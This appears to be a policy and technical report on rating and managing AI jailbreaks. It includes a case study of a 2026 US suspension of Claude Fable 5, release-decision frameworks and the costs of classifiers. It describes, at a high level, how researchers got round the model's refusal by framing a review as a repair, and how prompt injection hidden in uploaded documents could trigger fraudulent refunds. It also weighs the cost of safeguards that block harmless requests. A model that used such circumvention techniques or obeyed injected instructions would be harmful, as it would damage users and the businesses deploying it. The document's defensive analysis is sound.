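The state laws apply to the companies that develop the most advanced models. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the RAISE Act, even before its final amendments, did not separately regulate businesses that merely deploy AI. A hospital that builds an assistant on someone else's model therefore doesn't have to publish a safety policy under these laws. It still has to follow health and privacy law, and a patient harmed by the assistant could sue it for negligence.

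The EU divides responsibility more finely. A model's developer is its provider, a company that builds a product on the model is the provider of an AI system, and an organization that uses the finished product is a deployer. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists providing documentation to companies that build on the model as one of the developer's duties. Free open-source models are exempt unless they have systemic risk. A company that builds on a model can use this duty to ask what the developer knows about the model's limits, and can complain to the AI Office if it thinks the developer is breaking the rules.

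Companies that build AI systems for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, will have further duties from December 2027. The Act calls these systems "high-risk", a label that is easy to confuse with a developer's risk level, such as OpenAI's High. The Act's label depends on what the system is for, whereas OpenAI's describes what a model could do if misused. A shop that uses GPT-6.2 Astra to answer questions about deliveries is not using a high-risk system, but it would be if it used even a small model that could never help with a cyberattack to rank job applicants.

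The provider of a high-risk system must reduce its risks to an acceptable level and test it against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. The system must also resist attempts to change its output by exploiting its weaknesses. The Act leaves the thresholds to the provider here too.

Suppose a bank builds a loan system on a model that is rated medium for jailbreak resistance. The developer probably earned that rating in tests about weapons and malware. The bank needs to know how often instructions hidden in an applicant's uploaded document would get a loan approved. The rating doesn't measure this, so the bank has to run its own test. A 2% success rate for these attacks might be tolerable if an employee checks every approval, but not if the system pays out money automatically.

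A company that heavily changes a model can take on the developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, this generally happens when the change uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Ordinary customization uses far less. But even a little retraining can weaken a model's refusals, so the original model's rating may not apply to the customized version.

### Rules that may change

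Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The July version of the leading proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). One of the bill's two sponsors has since proposed letting stronger state laws stand, but the other had not yet agreed when Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) published *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

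The outcome could decide whether the Illinois audits ever take place. Developers that delay preparing for them are relying on the July version, which looks riskier since the sponsor proposed the change. California may also tighten its rules. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report proposals there for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. The power to order shutdowns would give regulators a more direct response to a dangerous jailbreak than SB 53 does, but they would need a way to decide which jailbreaks justify using it.

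### A file that can defend a release at medium

No law defines an acceptable jailbreak rating, so a developer that releases a model with a medium rating has to be able to show why the release was reasonable. The developer can use the same file of evidence for the EU report, the state laws and an outside auditor.

| Part of the file | What it should contain | Where it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rating sheet | Whether the rating covers a technique, a model or a risk; the scale, date and component scores; the tools used for comparison | Any review of what "medium" meant |
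| Test record | The model version, active safeguards, attacks, number of tries and expert hours, including the attacks that worked | EU duty to document adversarial testing |
| Policy check | The published policy as it stood on the day of release, with evidence for each condition | State laws and Illinois audits |
| Risk argument | The estimated misuse, the limit, and the allowance for error | EU Model Report |
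| Decision record | Who decided, what advice they had, and who objected | EU Model Report and board oversight |
| Conditions for reopening | Events that would make the decision wrong, with the response to each | Updates to the EU Model Report |
| Incident plan | Who judges whether an event qualifies, and the deadline in each place | EU and state incident reports |

A developer should check the model against its policy before the release, because a breach found afterwards has already been committed. If the model can't meet a condition in the policy, the developer can delay the release or change the policy. California allows changes, but the developer must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A developer that relaxes a limit shortly before a release should expect questions about the timing.

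A good risk argument makes claims that someone else, such as an auditor, can check, rather than just stating that "the residual risk is medium and therefore acceptable." For the hypothetical jailbreak that writes attack code for office software, the company could argue that the technique saves a competent attacker several days but isn't public, and that company policy allows release while every known technique is rated below high. It could add that engineers will block the technique within 14 days, and that if the technique leaks before then, the company will restrict the affected requests the same day.

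A company that builds on the model needs a shorter file. The company should keep the developer's documentation, its own test results, and a list of the data and systems the model can reach. It should also record who can switch the model off, because the developer may report a new jailbreak when nobody in charge is at work.

The developer's public statements must also match its file. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, except those made reasonably and in good faith. If two of five reviewers rated a biological jailbreak high and the other three rated it medium, the company may still be free to release the model. But it could break the law if its public report describes the medium rating as unanimous.

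## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, taking it off the market, because of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. The two sides had no agreed severity scale to settle the dispute, and Anthropic published its own draft scale only after the model had returned.

### From release to return

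Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities, so its safeguards had to keep the most dangerous of them from the public. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards. It also gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than it had given any earlier model, knowing that this would block more harmless requests.

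Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in the Glasswing programme, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. CNAS reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, and that US officials heard about it within days of the release. CNAS also says the Commerce Department intervened when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

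Anthropic received the department's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It was an export control, a legal restriction on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Americans could still use the models under the order, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Software developer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that contacted Fable 5 about once a minute that evening, and the script stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m.

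According to CNAS, the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation and advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

The models came back in stages. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations. Infosecurity Magazine reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that these organizations operate and defend critical infrastructure. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), the Commerce Secretary then announced the end of the controls on both models. Anthropic confirmed this on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably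 because the government could approve the organizations that used it.

### What each side claimed

The government made little of its case public. CNAS quotes the administration as saying that the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner". The source's credibility is a reason to take the report seriously, but it doesn't show how much the technique would help an attacker.

The better argument for caution concerns the abilities of Mythos, the model behind Fable 5. Techzine considers the jailbreak trivial, but it also mentions a report that the US National Security Agency had Mythos break into classified systems within hours. If there was a real chance that the Amazon technique gave the public access to such abilities, officials had reason to act before they knew how large that chance was.

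In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic complained that the government's letter contained no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It described the technique as essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. In its statement of 30 June, it added that one result included code for exploiting a flaw.

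Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, supported Anthropic after reading the report. Willison quotes her as saying that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris regards this as ordinary defensive work and argues that Anthropic couldn't remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

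Moussouris is the most useful outside witness because she had seen the evidence. However, Anthropic gave her the report, though she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her. Willison agrees with her but relies on her account. CNAS, writing while Fable 5 was still offline, treats the severity as unresolved. It agrees with the government that officials need a way to respond to dangerous jailbreaks, but considers the lack of an established process for doing so a serious problem.

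Personal relations may also have mattered. Willison quotes an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". If the source is right, the length of the suspension is a poor measure of how dangerous officials thought the technique was.

### What the comparison with weaker models proved

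Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, and several, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw. Anthropic's post doesn't give the exact requests or the number of tries, so outsiders can't check how closely the tests matched.

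If the results are right, they strongly suggest that the reported outputs gave attackers nothing new. Kimi K2.7 is especially relevant because, as Techzine notes, it is open-source, so an attacker could run it privately with no developer to suspend the account. This makes Anthropic's version of the marginal-risk argument stronger than usual, since attackers could still use Kimi K2.7 even if every other company improved its safeguards.

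But the tests covered only the outputs in Amazon's report. Known and planted flaws are useful for testing whether safeguards hold, because researchers can check the answers, but they are much less useful for measuring the most a jailbroken model can do. If a flaw is easy enough for Haiku 4.5 to exploit, researchers can't use it to tell whether the same technique would let Fable 5 find a flaw that otherwise only Mythos 5 could find.

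A better test would start with tasks that Mythos 5 can complete and other available models can't. Testers would use the Amazon technique on Fable 5 and count how many of those tasks it completed. If it completed none of 40 tasks chosen at random from a larger set, they could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the technique unlocked less than about 7.5% of the set. A single success would show that the technique could give an attacker something new.

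Anthropic's claim that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" therefore describes only what the researchers obtained. They or an attacker might have been able to obtain more.

### Where the technique fell in the safety margin

Anthropic argued that the technique reached only the safety margin, where Fable 5 blocks requests that are probably harmless. In July, it published a more detailed list, with four categories, of what its cyber classifiers should block. In that list, "dual use" means work that can help both attackers and defenders.

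| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Malware, ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
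| Benign | Debugging, repairing simple or known flaws | Allow, apart from classifier errors |

Most of the Amazon findings fit Anthropic's claim that the technique allowed only routine defensive work. Repairing known flaws is benign, and finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk. The demonstration code is harder to classify. Moussouris describes the researchers' scripts as tests of the repairs, but code that proves a flaw exists can also help an attacker. Developing exploits is in the high-risk category, and Anthropic says it blocks automatic exploit generation. Its claim therefore depends on treating the demonstration code as harmless because weaker models could also write it.

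The wide margin also made a dispute like this more likely. When a developer blocks more harmless requests, users have more ways to get past a block without reaching anything dangerous, and each can count as a jailbreak. If Fable 5 had agreed to review the code, the Amazon researchers would have had no refusal to get around for that task. However, a technique that works on harmless requests in the margin might, with some changes, also work on harmful ones. Anyone who reports such a technique should therefore also test clearly harmful requests and record where the model starts refusing again.

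### What UK AISI had found before the release

Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. On 30 June, Anthropic repeated that nobody had found one.

UK AISI had nevertheless developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, according to CNAS, which cites Anthropic's safety document for the model. The institute then took days to extend the technique to agentic work, in which the model carries out a task over many steps. Neither result contradicts Anthropic's claim, because a jailbreak can work throughout a long task without working for many different kinds of request.

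CNAS proposes separate ratings for a jailbreak's "universality", the range of requests it unlocks, and its "depth", whether it works for single questions, longer conversations or extended agentic tasks. A narrow jailbreak with great depth can be worse than a broad one that works only for single questions, because the model then does much of the attacker's work.

The meaning of "no universal jailbreak" also depends on the cutoff for calling a jailbreak universal. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic used the term for a method that unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities", without giving a percentage, so a technique that unlocked half of all harmful cyber requests might not count. CNAS doesn't report what share of requests UK AISI's technique unlocked, or whether Anthropic blocked it before the launch. Without those details, "no universal jailbreak" could describe either a very resistant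 model or one with a serious weakness in one area.

Franco measured a 0.4% success rate on cybersecurity goals, which supports the view that Fable 5 was hard to misuse for cyberattacks but doesn't show what a particular technique like Amazon's could get the model to do.

### Scoring the Amazon technique

Anthropic had not published its CJS scale when the government acted, but applying it afterwards shows what the two sides disagreed about. This example again assumes that each axis runs from 0 to 4 and that each level above zero covers a quarter of the 16 possible points. The scores are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic or the government.

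Suppose reviewers give the technique 2 for breadth, because it worked on several flaws but all involved similar work. They give it 2 for ease of weaponization, because the request was simple but the researchers had to complete several steps by hand. On 12 June, Amazon and the government were keeping the technique confidential, so its discoverability was 0. By 16 June, the press had described the main idea, so its discoverability had risen to 4.

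| Capability gain | Total and level on 12 June | Total and level on 16 June |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No total: informational | No total: informational |
| 1 | 5: medium | 9: high |
| 2 | 6: medium | 10: high |
| 3 | 7: medium | 11: high |
| 4 | 8: medium | 12: high |

On Anthropic's assumptions, weaker models can do everything the technique unlocked, so the capability gain is 0 and the scoring stops there, regardless of publicity. If officials instead believed that the technique gave the public even a little of what only Mythos 5 could do, the gain would be at least 1, and the technique would have rated medium on the day of the order and high four days later.

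The government could have had a greater fear that the technique would unlock most of Mythos 5's cyber abilities. Capability gain and breadth would then both score 4. With the other scores unchanged, the total on 12 June would be 10 (high), and publication would raise it to 14 (critical). The two sides would then also disagree about breadth, but only because they disagree about what else the technique could unlock.

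Programmers ask coding models to repair code every day, so a reviewer could also reasonably have treated the technique as public and given it a discoverability score of 4 from the start. With any capability gain above zero, the technique would then have been rated high on 12 June.

Moussouris defends the model by arguing that Anthropic can't remove the behaviour without damaging a useful ability. That could raise the rating, because the CJS draft treats the lack of a quick fix as a possible reason for a higher rating when a technique provides some capability gain. Her argument helps Anthropic only if the technique gives attackers nothing new.

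The scale would therefore not have ended the dispute by itself, but it would have shown that the two sides needed to test capability gain and that arguing about whether the jailbreak was "narrow" could not settle it. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported attack and its variants, and test them on models from across the industry. That would produce a capability gain score from someone other than the developer.

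### How Anthropic repaired the model

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

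Anthropic is the source for both CAISI's opinion and the tests of weaker models. Resilient Cyber claims that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post attributes only the general opinion to CAISI. The reported opinion is notable because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order while the old safeguards were in place. But safeguards can be very strong overall and still have one dangerous gap, so the testers' opinion and the department's order could both be reasonable.

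The 99% figure also applies only to the technique in the report. The test doesn't measure how often an attacker could get past the classifier by modifying that technique. Anthropic relies partly on monitoring to catch such attempts. When it launched Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, although it acknowledges that this has real drawbacks for its relations with customers.

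The new classifier wrongly blocks more requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The number can be large because harmless requests far outnumber attacks. Suppose programmers send Fable 5 a million harmless coding requests a day, and attackers send another 100 that use the Amazon technique. A classifier that stops 99 of the attacks but blocks an extra 0.5% of the harmless requests would interrupt 5,000 of them, or about 50 for every attack it stops. If the technique gives attackers no capability gain, stopping those 99 attacks does little to reduce harm.

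Users can see the effect of the margin. Resilient Cyber reports that asking Fable 5 to find recent research on jailbreaks triggered a classifier, which passed the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic sends blocked requests to this older model and notifies the user, so after a false alarm the user often gets a weaker answer rather than none.

This arrangement limits capability gain because an attacker can't use doubtful requests to reach abilities that only the newer model has if Opus 4.8 handles them all. A person whom the new classifier blocks might still get much the same result from Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. The drawback for programmers is that they lose the newer model's abilities when Opus 4.8 handles their difficult but legitimate work.

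### Releasing a model while its severity is in dispute

The end of the export controls doesn't prove that either side was right about the technique. The government may have lifted them because the new classifier removed a real danger, or because further evidence showed that the danger was small. Anthropic never accepted that the jailbreak was serious. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic and the Commerce Department reached an agreement based on new safeguards after weeks of negotiation. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

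Besides a repair, Anthropic promised to give government testers expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research, and a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Officials had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but broader access and faster reports would give them more evidence of their own in the next dispute, however severe this one was.

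The government did not announce a severity level at which it would restrict other models. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments." Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were on the market with much broader jailbreaks. Officials could defend treating Fable 5 differently because its underlying model is more capable, but they would then be judging the model's risk as well as the jailbreak's severity. A developer therefore can't predict from a medium rating alone whether the government would restrict its model, since the response might also depend on how capable the model is.

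The case also provides little evidence about how much harm a known jailbreak causes after release. Fable 5 was available for only three days before the order, and attackers might have needed longer to use the technique in a serious operation. Even if investigators found no misuse in that period, this would not show that leaving the model online was safe.

Other developers had to respond without knowing the government's standard. Techzine reports that OpenAI held back the public release of its GPT-5.6 models and chose a staggered release instead, and suggests the company was "spooked" by what had happened to Anthropic. Anthropic does not oppose government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

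A developer can prepare for part of this before a release. If it has already recorded what weaker models can do on the tasks its safeguards block, it can answer a new report within hours rather than weeks. It can also arrange for an outside evaluator to repeat the comparison, so officials don't have to rely on the company's word. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality in June, it could have obeyed the order and kept both models available to Americans.

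## Choosing between release, limited access and delay

A medium rating describes how serious a jailbreak is, but a release team still has to decide what to do about it. Security teams face the same problem with flaws in ordinary software, which they rate with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The NVD, the US government's database of these flaws, counts scores from 4.0 to 6.9 as medium. For years, federal agencies and many companies also used the score to set repair deadlines.

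The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns against assessing risk from the base score alone, because the score covers only the flaw itself and not where the software runs. Resilient Cyber cites research in which prioritizing fixes by CVSS severity was no better than picking them at random.

### From a score to a decision

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a method for deciding what to do about a flaw. A security team answers a few questions about the flaw and the affected system, then looks up the action in a table written in advance. *Blueprint* (2026), a guide to the method, explains that software vendors, users and others can each adapt it to their own decisions.

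US federal policy moved in this direction on 10 June 2026, when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which is separate from CAISI) changed how civilian agencies must set deadlines for repairing security flaws. CISA's directive, *BOD 26-04* (2026), bases the deadline on four facts rather than on the CVSS score: whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers have already exploited the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether the attack gives them partial or total control.

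Resilient Cyber describes this as replacing CVSS with SSVC, which is nearly right. CISA's announcement (2026) doesn't mention SSVC, but CERT/CC, which maintains the method, presents the directive's table as an SSVC decision tree in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. Securin's *SSVC Just Got Teeth* points out that CISA left out two of the method's usual questions, on the organization's mission and on public well-being. Agencies have therefore adopted a reduced version, and its deadlines apply from 7 December 2026.

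The full table has 16 rows, including these five:

| Attackers have exploited it | Outsiders can reach the system | Attack can be automated | Control gained | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Total | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| No | No | No | Total | Next major upgrade |
| Yes | No | No | Partial | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

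The first two rows could describe the same flaw on two computers, one inside an office network and one on the public internet. Both would have the same CVSS base score. ENKVA, a security newsletter, describes five flaws that CISA added to its list of exploited flaws in mid-June. CISA set three-day deadlines for the four that attackers could reach over the internet without logging in, and a deadline of about two weeks for the one that required a login.

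At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1% of flaws needed a fix within three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. CISA has an interest in presenting the deadlines as manageable. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

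Release teams can borrow the method of vulnerability scoring systems, but they need their own questions. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, scored 56 attacks on language models with CVSS, SSVC and two other systems, and the scores barely differed between attacks. Three language models did the scoring, and the researchers averaged and rounded the results, which may have hidden some real differences. It is still plausible that, as they argue, the scores were similar because questions about service outages and stolen data don't fit an attack that mainly changes what a model will write.

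### Six questions for a medium rating

A release team can work through the following questions in order.

| Question | Answer that favours release | Answer that favours limited access or delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What did the raters assess? | The same model and safeguards that users will get | An earlier version, or different safeguards |
| 2. What could the model do at worst? | Little harm, even with its safeguards off | Severe harm |
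| 3. Who will get access? | Users whom the developer can identify | Anyone, anonymously |
| 4. What tools does the model control? | None | Payments, live systems or other people's data |
| 5. Can the developer patch or withdraw it? | Yes, within days | No, or only for some users |
| 6. How soon would someone notice abuse? | Before an attacker could finish | Afterwards, or never |

The team should first ask whether the rating applies to the version it plans to deploy, because a rating for another version won't help it answer the remaining questions. If testers rated the model without its production classifiers, the team should test it with them before going further.

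The second question can also lead to an early decision. If even a complete jailbreak would do little harm, and the model controls nothing important, the developer can release it and fix the vulnerability during routine work. But a weak model with access to a payment system can still do damage, so the developer should check the fourth question before making that decision.

Access and tools determine how many people could exploit the jailbreak and how much each of them could do. The last two questions are about whether the developer could correct a mistake. Monitoring and repair prevent harm only if:

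time to notice abuse + time to respond < time the attacker needs

If monitoring takes two days to detect a jailbreak technique and engineers take three days to block it, the developer can stop a fraud that needs three weeks of work with the model, but not a cyberattack that needs one afternoon.

The release team won't know the answers to some questions. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless there is evidence that they can't. The team could likewise assume the unfavourable answer whenever it doesn't know, which would also give the people who want to release the model a reason to find out.

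Limited access makes sense when the model could do severe harm, the developer hosts it, and some users are trustworthy enough to have it now. Delay makes sense when the team would use the extra time for something specific, such as finishing a fix or completing a test. If the delay has no set task and end date, the team will face the same decision a month later with no new evidence. Delay is also the safer choice when the developer can't undo the release.

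### One medium technique in three deployments

A hypothetical jailbreak gets a model to write attack code for known flaws in one kind of office software. It saves a competent attacker several days, takes some practice to use, and isn't public. It is rated medium in all three deployments below, but the sensible decision is different in each.

| | Hosted general assistant | Bank's customer-service tool | Open-weight release |
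|---|---|---|---|
| Worst result | Faster attacks on office software | Fraudulent refunds or leaked account data | Anything the model can do without safeguards |
| Who gets access | Anyone with an account | The bank's customers | Anyone |
| Tools it controls | None | Account records and refunds | Whatever the user connects |
| Patch or withdrawal | The developer can do both | The developer can patch it, and the bank can switch it off | Neither, for copies people have downloaded |
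| Time to notice abuse | About two days | Depends on the bank's checks | Possibly never |
| Decision | Release with a repair deadline | Release after limiting the tool | Delay |

The developer can release the hosted assistant if it commits to blocking the technique within 14 days, and to restricting the affected requests on the same day if the technique leaks. Monitoring wouldn't stop the first attacker, who could get the code in less than two days. The release is acceptable mainly because the code adds little to what experts can already do. If the technique instead got the assistant to find unknown flaws, that two-day window would be unacceptable, and the developer should limit access until it had a fix.

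A criminal has little reason to get attack code from a bank's chatbot when a general assistant is available. The bank should worry more about whether the same technique or another can make the chatbot misuse its access. One common method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or uploaded document.

Models differ widely in how well they resist prompt injection. iAfrica reports that in Gray Swan's tests, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. As a rough illustration, suppose the same rates applied to the bank's tool, 1,000 people each tried 15 attacks, and everyone who succeeded got one refund of the largest amount the tool can approve. The bank would then pay about 23 of these refunds if the tool ran on Argon and about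 943 if it ran on Nemotron.

| Largest refund without an employee's approval | Loss at a 2.3% success rate | Loss at a 94.3% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $1,150 | $47,150 |
| $5,000 | $115,000 | About $4.7 million |

The bank loses less with the weaker model and a $50 limit than with the stronger model and a $5,000 limit. An attacker who finds a working method will repeat it, so the limit should apply to each customer's daily total. The tool should also have access only to the logged-in customer's records. With these restrictions, the bank can release the tool if the developer agrees to report new jailbreaks to the bank and an employee can switch the tool off at any hour.

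Publishing a model's weights makes its medium jailbreak rating almost irrelevant, because users can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and then they don't need a jailbreak. The developer should therefore test what the model can do without safeguards. If it is no more capable than existing open-weight models, publishing it adds little risk. If it could do severe harm, the developer shouldn't publish the weights, even if every known jailbreak is rated low.

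Delay is the right choice if the developer hasn't yet done that test. In the meantime, the developer could offer the model as a hosted service and learn how people try to misuse it. A delay also gives potential targets of attacks time to improve their defences. CNAS suggests that when a jailbreak lets people use a model for cyberattacks, the government could help protect the systems attackers are likely to target.

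In this case, that means getting companies to update their office software, which is slow. Verizon found that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, and that a full fix took a median of 43 days, according to a CISA blog post quoted by CyberScoop. A delay of two or three weeks would leave many organizations exposed.

### What the conditions on a release cost

A developer can choose among several conditions for releasing a model, and each makes the model less useful, more expensive to run or slower to reach users.

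**Tighter classifiers.** Attacks are rare, so even an accurate classifier blocks many more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 of a service's 10 million requests are malicious, and its classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would block 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

malicious requests stopped = 100 × 0.99 = 99

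harmless requests blocked = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about one blocked request in a hundred is malicious. The developer may still find this acceptable, because a wrongful refusal usually wastes a few minutes of someone's time, while a missed attack could do far more harm. But each further improvement in detection requires more wrongful refusals than the last. If a stricter setting caught 99.9% of malicious requests and blocked 0.5% of harmless ones, it would stop about one more malicious request and refuse 40,000 more harmless ones. If each wrongful refusal costs $1, the stricter setting is worthwhile only if a missed request does more than about $44,000 of damage on average.

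The 99% figure also means different things depending on how many people send the malicious requests. If 100 people send one each, about one of them succeeds. If one person sends all 100, that person will probably succeed at least once, and suspending the account would do more to stop them than tightening the classifier.

Testers should measure both how often a model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. *FORTRESS* (2025) pairs each of 500 harmful requests written by experts with a harmless version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the safer models in that test, but it also refused the harmless versions most often. That model is now old, but developers still face the same trade-off, as Anthropic did when its repair of Fable 5 blocked more ordinary coding requests.

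Limiting access to users with verified identities deters some attackers and makes suspensions more effective, because a banned user can't easily open another account. It would also let a developer offer more help to professionals, such as security staff who attack systems with permission. Anthropic expects to block this work in Fable 5 for now. But verification costs money, creates a store of sensitive data, and excludes people who lack the right documents or don't want to share them. It also doesn't stop a criminal who steals or buys a verified account.

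With staged access, the developer can start with a small group and let in more people as evidence accumulates. Early users will find many of the false alarms and some of the weaknesses, but they are a poor guide to misuse because the developer chose them for being trustworthy. A month without abuse among 500 vetted companies is weak evidence of what will happen when anyone can sign up. Staged access mainly disadvantages small firms and independent researchers, who are likely to get access last.

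**Monitoring.** Staff can't read everything a classifier flags. If the 10 million requests in the example arrive in one day, reviewing the roughly 10,100 blocked requests at five minutes each would take 105 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing only accounts with repeated blocks takes much less time. If each user sends ten requests a day and false alarms are random, fewer than one innocent user in the million would have three or more blocked requests. An attacker who sends ten malicious requests would almost certainly have that many.

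Some users trigger more false alarms than others. A security researcher may set off the classifier all day with legitimate work, so a rule that suspends accounts after three blocks would affect researchers most. A person should read the conversation before a long suspension, which requires the company to store conversations and let employees read some of them.

A repair deadline stops a known jailbreak from staying open indefinitely, but it can also push engineers into a crude fix that blocks too much. Some jailbreaks may have no quick fix. The law firm Wiley Rein criticizes CISA's directive on similar grounds in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calling the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and noting that the guidance doesn't cover flaws with no patch.

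The developer therefore needs to decide in advance what happens if the deadline passes without a working fix. Under FedRAMP's rules, for example, a provider can avoid a full repair by making a flaw impossible to reach over the internet or to exploit automatically. The equivalent for a jailbreak is to turn off the affected function, or offer it only to verified users, until the fix works.

### How outsiders report jailbreaks

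After release, many more people will look for jailbreaks, and the developer needs them to report what they find. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argue in AI Frontiers that current reporting channels are badly suited to jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and would probably benefit from better channels, but both writers have reported jailbreaks themselves.

Researchers found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both ran programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but participants had to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a severity grade based on criteria they couldn't see. A participant who found that the same technique worked on another company's model might not be free to warn that company.

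Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either had no programme for reporting security flaws or excluded jailbreaks from it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google prefers that people report jailbreaks through the feedback options in its products, because it considers jailbreaks a long-term problem that many teams have to work on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these options and found no way to describe a jailbreak method, only to complain about a single answer.

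Companies may also have a legal reason to ignore reports of jailbreaks. A written record that a company knew about a jailbreak could help someone who later sues it for negligence.

Some secrecy is justified, since publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it would help attackers. Under a software security embargo, the researcher stays quiet for a limited period, often a few months, and can then publish. Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is closer to this approach. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish the findings at a time agreed with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, so a researcher who wants money might sell the technique to criminals instead.

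Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by a common standard and warn every affected developer at once. CERT/CC has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC. A clearinghouse would give developers less control over severity grades, but it would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal.

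Poor reporting channels also make medium ratings less reliable. A technique can be rated medium because nobody outside the company seems to know about it, but a developer that gives outsiders no way to report jailbreaks can't conclude much from a lack of reports. It should rate the technique as though others will find it soon.

### Retesting and reopening the decision

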